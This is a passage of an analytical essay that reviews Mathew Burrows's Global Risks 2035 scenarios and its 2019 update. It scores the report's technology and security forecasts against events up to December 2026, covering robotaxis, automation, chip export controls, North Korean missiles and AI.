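Burrows replaced the five futures of 2016 with three scenarios. He thought the world was already slipping into A New Bipolarity, in which China forms the core of one economic sphere and the United States and Europe form the other. As each side cuts investment in the other, the chance of eventual conflict grows. People who stand to gain from military spending push for more of it, as they did during the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Other Asian countries don't want to choose a side, and emerging economies grow more slowly behind the new trade barriers.

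Technology helps to cause this split. Western governments limit Chinese access to sensitive industries because they fear losing intellectual property, and both sides then add restrictions and grow more suspicious of each other. In the 2016 New Cold War scenario, technology mattered mostly as a weapon after the quarrel had begun. The 2019 update better explains how a rivalry might build before anyone attacks. It is less useful to a government whose companies really are losing secrets, because Burrows doesn't say which restrictions it could safely impose.

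World Restored is the kind of hopeful scenario he had left out in 2016. Slower growth causes popular unrest, and the G20 governments eventually reform world trade. Containing China becomes too expensive for the United States. China's attempt to speed up innovation while suppressing freedoms "hits a brick wall". Xi is eased out, nationalist governments in the West lose power, and climate change and failing states give the major powers more reasons to cooperate. They agree to curb military spending and negotiate new treaties to ban or limit space, biological and cyber weapons.

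None of these treaties covers AI, although Burrows had just described it as a dual-use technology that China might turn to military ends faster than the United States. The scenario also implicitly answers the question from chapter 7 by assuming that China cannot innovate well enough without political freedom. If China can do so, one of the main pressures for compromise disappears.

In A Descent into Chaos, the worst of the three scenarios, a deep economic reversal in China spreads to its trading partners in the developing world and then to the advanced economies. Governments fall or become harsher, and many countries keep controls on capital after the crisis has passed. The United States withdraws from the Middle East, where Iran soon goes to war with Saudi Arabia and Israel. Technology has a small part in this scenario. Before the crash, the US government tightens limits on Chinese investment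 in high technology and on Chinese students in science and engineering at leading universities. Chinese students earned 12 percent of the doctorates American universities awarded in these subjects in 2017, so such limits would weaken one of the international ties Burrows was counting on.

Burrows's scenarios depend heavily on how China reacts to a setback, and that reaction varies. In 2016 he warned that a power past its peak may turn aggressive. In World Restored, disappointing technology and slow growth help bring about a compromise, while in A Descent into Chaos a deeper slump destabilizes the Chinese government. The size of the setback may explain some of the difference, but Burrows doesn't say how large it would have to be to lead to collapse or war rather than compromise.

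### From terrorists to governments

None of the three scenarios in the 2019 update continues Strange Bedfellows, the 2016 scenario in which governments unite against well-armed terrorists. Burrows had already dropped it in the Atlantic Council's *Western Options in a Multipolar World* (2017), whose three scenarios are a more nationalist China, cooperation based on "shared interests, not values", and a return to two blocs. He still wrote in that paper that robotics and biotechnology would make armed groups deadlier, but he no longer made them the focus of a scenario. Two years later, he was writing about technology chiefly as a source of state power and of disputes between states.

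The change fits Burrows's view, which he already held in 2016, that war between major powers had become the greater danger. But the update contains almost no warning about biological technology in private hands, even though the biological tools that alarmed him in 2016 were no harder to obtain in 2019.

Burrows also made his earlier forecast sound more certain than it was. In 2016 he wrote that if the world split into two camps, "conflict would be almost inevitable". In the 2019 recap, he wrote that "war seemed inevitable" in that scenario, though the conflict he described in 2016 could have stopped short of full-scale war. Elsewhere in the 2016 report, he wrote that war "is not, and should not be, inevitable" as the West adjusted to China's rise. He also thought strong leadership could still stop the slide described in A New Bipolarity.

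### The plea for foresight and the reception

Burrows ends the update by asking governments to invest in strategic foresight. He lists crises that caught them unprepared, including the financial crash, the annexation of Crimea and the Brexit vote, and says that policymakers now react to events instead of carrying out plans. Foresight was already at the top of the 2016 report's checklist, but Burrows presents his request as an addition to that report, which he says made a plea for leadership. The OECD's *The Strategic Foresight System of the Government of Flanders, Belgium* credits the complaint about policymakers to a 2018 publication by Burrows and Gnad, so that was not new either.

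It is less clear whether governments lack foresight. Axios' *A world of rising risks and little leadership*, based partly on an interview with Burrows, observed that most of his worst cases come from failing to act on foreseeable problems, such as debt, climate change and struggling middle classes. Burrows told Axios that "these things are fixable". If so, governments can already see the dangers and need the will to act more than they need new scenarios. Burrows partly acknowledges this when he quotes Nik Gowing and Chris Langdon on the "executive myopia" of leaders who won't consider unwelcome possibilities, but a foresight office can do little to help such leaders if they won't read its reports.

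The report received little coverage, most of it about geopolitics. Axios focused on the end of American dominance and the growing risk of war with China, and mentioned disruptive technologies only in passing. A blog entry, *Global risks 2035 update*, listed the three main findings and added "No real surprises, really." In *Global Risks 2035 Update*, the summary service getAbstract rated the report 8 and recommended it to strategists in government and business.

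Technology was more prominent in *Tougher test than Cold War*, a column in which Frederick Kempe, the Atlantic Council's president, promoted his organisation's work. He discussed the three scenarios alongside that week's news that China had switched on the world's largest 5G network, while Washington was urging other countries not to install Chinese equipment. He expected similar battles over artificial intelligence and quantum computing.

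## The technology forecasts compared with events up to 2026

Some of Burrows's statements about technology are easier to test than others. He dated only a few, such as his forecast that North Korea would have intercontinental missiles in ten to fifteen years. His remark that engineers had perfected self-driving cars describes 2016, so it can be checked against evidence from that time. On productivity he passed on the view of optimists such as Bill Gates, so any mistake is more theirs than his. He called his choice of leading technologies a hunch. The scenarios are conditional. In A New Bipolarity, Burrows describes what would follow if the United States and China kept cutting investment in each other, and a reader can check only whether the early steps have happened.

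| Statement | Kind | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving technology is ready, but law and public doubt hold it back (2016) | Claim about the present | Driverless taxis reached the public in 2020 and still made serious errors on freeways in 2026 | Wrong |
| Information technology and automation will lead until 2035 (2016) | Hunch | AI dominates investment, but clean energy has also grown very fast | Mostly right so far |
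| Machines will displace workers faster than they retrain (2016) | Forecast without a date | US unemployment fell until 2019; AI has since begun to cost jobs | Not borne out at first, now open |
| Productivity gains need at least five to seven years to appear (2016) | Optimists' forecast | No clear surge by 2023 | Late |
| China will lead in some fields but not overall by 2035 (2016) | Experts' forecast | The United States leads in AI, China in renewable energy | Holding |
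| The internet and technical standards will divide (2019) | Forecast and scenario | 5G kept one standard, while chip controls split the hardware market | Partly right |
| North Korea will have intercontinental missiles in ten to fifteen years (2016) | Dated forecast | First test in July 2017 | Wrong |

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving technology was not ready in 2016. In a December 2015 report to California's motor vehicle regulator, Google listed 341 occasions over about 424,000 miles when a test driver had taken over from the car, mostly because the system had detected a fault.

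Arizona is a rough test of Burrows's explanation for the delay. Its governor welcomed tests of self-driving cars in 2015, and few laws restricted them. Even there, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public until October 2020.

By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. But that month California barred its cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

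The law did hold self-driving cars back in 2026, because of how the cars had driven. Regulators were largely responding to problems that engineers had not yet solved, whereas Burrows had treated the engineering as finished and the law as a separate obstacle.

### The hunch about leading technologies

*Global Trends 2030* had sorted coming technologies into four groups: information, automation and manufacturing, resources, and health. Burrows guessed that the first two would get "the biggest traction" by 2035. He also quoted a forecast by the International Federation of Robotics that China would have more factory robots than any other country by 2017. That forecast was correct, and in *World Robotics 2025* the federation counted more than two million factory robots working in China.

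The case for information technology is even stronger. The Stimson Center, the Washington think tank where Burrows now works, attributes 40 percent of American economic growth and 80 percent of stock market growth to AI in its *Top 10 Global Risks* for 2026.

Burrows was less successful in ranking the other two groups lower. In McKinsey's list of twelve disruptive technologies, which he used in 2016, renewable energy had the smallest economic potential, at $0.2 to $0.3 trillion a year. By 2024, according to the Stimson Center, wind, solar and battery technologies accounted for more than a quarter of China's economic growth. He had cited the high cost of building smart electricity grids as a reason for caution about new energy systems, but he did not discuss how far equipment prices might fall.

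### Jobs and productivity

The forecast that machines would displace people faster than they could retrain did badly in its first three years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American unemployment fell from 5 percent in September 2016 to 3.5 percent in September 2019. These figures aren't conclusive, because they leave out people who have stopped looking for work, and Burrows was worried about those people. Still, if robots had been pushing workers out on the scale he feared, unemployment would probably not have fallen so far.

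Burrows was right that skilled occupations were at risk too, and the evidence for this has since grown. The Stimson Center reports that AI is already contributing to job losses and hiring freezes, and that some chief executives expect it to replace half of America's white-collar workers. It also finds little urgency about rethinking training, which was Burrows's other worry. It cites a 2024 estimate by the International Monetary Fund that AI will affect 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, though the Fund thought roughly half of the affected workers might benefit. It is still unclear how fast people are retraining, so nobody can say whether Burrows's comparison holds.

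The optimists' five-to-seven-year period for productivity ended between 2021 and 2023. Output per hour in American business fell in 2022. In its 2025 releases, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put average growth since the end of 2019 at 1.8 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and 2.1 percent since 1947. Over seven years, the improvement on the previous cycle adds up to about 2 percent more output per hour, a welcome gain but not a revolution. The 1.8 percent rate is also above the 1.3 percent that Gordon forecast, though the Bureau's measure excludes farms and government and so differs slightly from his.

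Around the end of 2025 the Stimson Center still described productivity gains at companies trying out AI as "so far elusive". That description is now out of date, at least in software. Engineer's Codex, in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), describes how GitHub rebuilt the more than 800,000 lines of code behind its coding agent in about three and a half months. The engineer who led the work said the AI cost about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. The optimists may therefore turn out to be right, several years late. But in 2016 Gates and others were talking about robotics and automation as well as AI, and the gains at GitHub came from a kind of AI that did not yet exist.

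### The American lead and the divided market

The scientists' forecast that China would not take the overall lead by 2035 is so far one of the better ones in the 2016 report. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available AI models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. But China is ahead in energy. According to the Stimson Center, it has 74 percent of the large solar and wind capacity under construction worldwide, compared with 5.9 percent for the United States.

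The lead in AI is narrower than a ranking suggests, because a country can do well with cheaper, slightly worse products. The Stimson Center notes that Chinese companies concentrate on practical applications and give their models away, which may appeal to developing countries that already use Chinese networks.

The forecast of a divided internet partly came true, but not in the way Burrows described. The separate 5G standards that experts feared in 2019 did not appear. Huawei and its European competitors build equipment to the same international standard, so phones in a country that bars Huawei can still connect to phones in China. Governments have quarrelled over whose equipment to buy.

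The division is deeper in computing hardware. Burrows expected Western governments to limit Chinese access to sensitive technology, and in October 2022 Washington began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese laboratories could still rent Nvidia's chips in data centres abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) that, since November 19, companies have also needed an American licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms.

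The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to American chips. This supports Burrows's general picture of two spheres drawing apart, but the separation was still incomplete in 2026, since a leading Chinese laboratory depended on American chips. His 2019 examples were investment, students and mobile networks. A government that prepared only for those would have missed the restrictions on chips, which have probably mattered most for AI.

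### North Korea's missiles

The clearest miss was about North Korea. In 2016 Burrows wrote that the country would have developed intercontinental ballistic missiles in ten to fifteen years, or between 2026 and 2031. It tested one on July 4, 2017, ten months after the report appeared, and a larger one that November with enough range to reach the whole of the United States. North Korea fired both almost straight up, so the tests did not show that a warhead would survive re-entry or hit a target. Even so, the forecast was about nine years too late, and reviewers had said Global Trends tended to err in the same direction.

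Burrows also forecast that by 2035 political and economic change would "most likely" lead North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons completely. Nine years remain, but so far the trend is away from disarmament. The Stimson Center's *Top Ten Global Risks*, the equivalent list for 2025, describes solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, tactical nuclear weapons and a constitution that now commits the country to keeping its arsenal. The two North Korea forecasts matter more for policy than the one about cars, because a government that believed both would have thought it had a decade to prepare and a good chance that the danger would disappear.

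### What neither report foresaw

In 2016 Burrows described AI as machinery that replaces labour, and in 2019 as something states compete for. He did not foresee general-purpose language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can write, translate, program and answer questions without being designed separately for each task. He also did not foresee AI agents, which use these models to carry out long tasks by themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* now calls AI a "general-purpose capability" that is entering biological research, cyber operations and military decisions. Burrows wrote about all three subjects in 2016 but did not connect them to AI.

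The omission affects forecasts that were otherwise sound. Burrows expected the gap between criminals' cyber tools and those of states to narrow because criminal organisations would become more adept. An attacker can now rely more on a capable model than on skill. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. A criminal would find a real attack harder, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no one was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access. Even so, Burrows's argument about falling costs applies more strongly here than he could have known.

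AI has also begun to do research, including research on AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If it is even roughly right, it weakens a basic assumption of long-range forecasting, that the number and skill of human researchers determine how fast technology improves. None of Burrows's scenarios includes technology speeding up its own development.

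Law and diplomacy were closer to his expertise, but the four technologies he listed in 2016 as needing rules did not include AI, which has since become a major subject of legislation. By the end of 2024, the Stimson Center counted more than 120 AI bills pending in Congress and legislation pending in 45 states. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York will do so from January 2027, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on November 30, 2026 that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on human control of AI.

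### What a forecaster could have known

Much of the discussion about AI's other effects and risks was already public in 2016, though it would be unfair to expect a foreign-policy analyst to have predicted language models when most AI researchers did not. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with dangers from new technology, published an open letter signed by many leading AI researchers. An accompanying paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, covered the effect of AI on employment, legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and the problem of keeping advanced systems under human control. Of these subjects, Burrows dealt at length only with employment.

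In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Many experts had thought this was about ten years away. The match was good evidence that AI was progressing faster than expected, and a careful reader of the news might have concluded that AI deserved its own chapter. It was weaker evidence of what would come next, because Go has fixed rules and a computer can play millions of practice games against itself, which isn't possible in most human work.

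The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016, a month too late for Burrows to use, although officials had announced public workshops on the subject in May. The report discussed jobs, safety, fairness, autonomous weapons and international cooperation. The American government therefore saw AI as a subject for policy, but it expected slower progress than occurred, agreeing with the experts who thought AI with general human abilities was at least decades away. Burrows also expected slower progress, and he did not treat AI as a subject for policy, though enough was known that summer for him to have done so.

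Burrows had less excuse in October 2019, when he left AI out of the treaties in World Restored. OpenAI had announced its language model GPT-2 that February and at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Forty-two countries had adopted the OECD's principles on AI in May, and the G20 had endorsed principles based on them in June. Burrows also called China's industrial programme, Made in China 2025, "Made in China 2030". He seems to have confused it with a separate plan, published in 2017, that aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. He did not name that plan, although it was more relevant to his argument.

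### Later surveys and Burrows's later views

The Atlantic Council now surveys a large group about AI every year. For *Global Foresight 2025* (2025), it surveyed 357 strategists and forecasters in late 2024, and 58 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on global affairs over ten years, 7 points more than a year earlier. For *Global Foresight 2036*, it surveyed 447 people in late 2025, and that share slipped to 56 percent. The share who named job losses and disruption from technology as the biggest threat to prosperity rose from 6 to 14 percent. When asked who would lead in innovation in 2036, 47 percent chose the United States and 44 percent China. By then, 58 percent expected artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task". Surveys like these show how much experts disagree and how their opinions change, which one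 author's scenarios can't. But they don't explain how any of this would come about, as Burrows tried to do when he traced a path from factory robots to weaker international institutions. The 58 percent figure for artificial general intelligence is also not a probability, because a respondent who is barely persuaded counts the same as one who is certain. The respondents came from the Council's own network and specialised in strategy rather than AI. About half were Americans, and roughly three-quarters were over fifty.

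Burrows has moved to the Stimson Center, where he leads the Strategic Foresight Hub, according to his staff profile, *Mathew Burrows*. The closest he has come to a later assessment of AI is in the Center's yearly risk lists, which draw on their writers' forecasting experience at the National Intelligence Council. A group writes the lists, so some of the judgments in them may not be his. Unlike the 2016 and 2019 reports, the lists give each risk a probability.

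In its list for 2025, the Stimson Center treated AI as a problem of governance. It warned that there were no national or global standards, mentioned predictions of artificial general intelligence by 2030 and feared "a race to the bottom" between countries with different rules. A year later, it called AI "the great disruptor" and mentioned the fear that AI could make humans extinct. It gave more space to the danger that AI would achieve much less than investors had paid for and that a financial bubble might burst in 2026.

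The financial warning has proved fairly accurate. On November 5, 2026 the Nasdaq index fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). The fall was sharp, but it was not the crash the Center had in mind. The Center's technical doubts have proved less accurate. Its list cited experts who thought current models "fundamentally break down on complex tasks". In September 2026, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A mathematician disputes who deserves credit for the method, but a computer has checked the proof.
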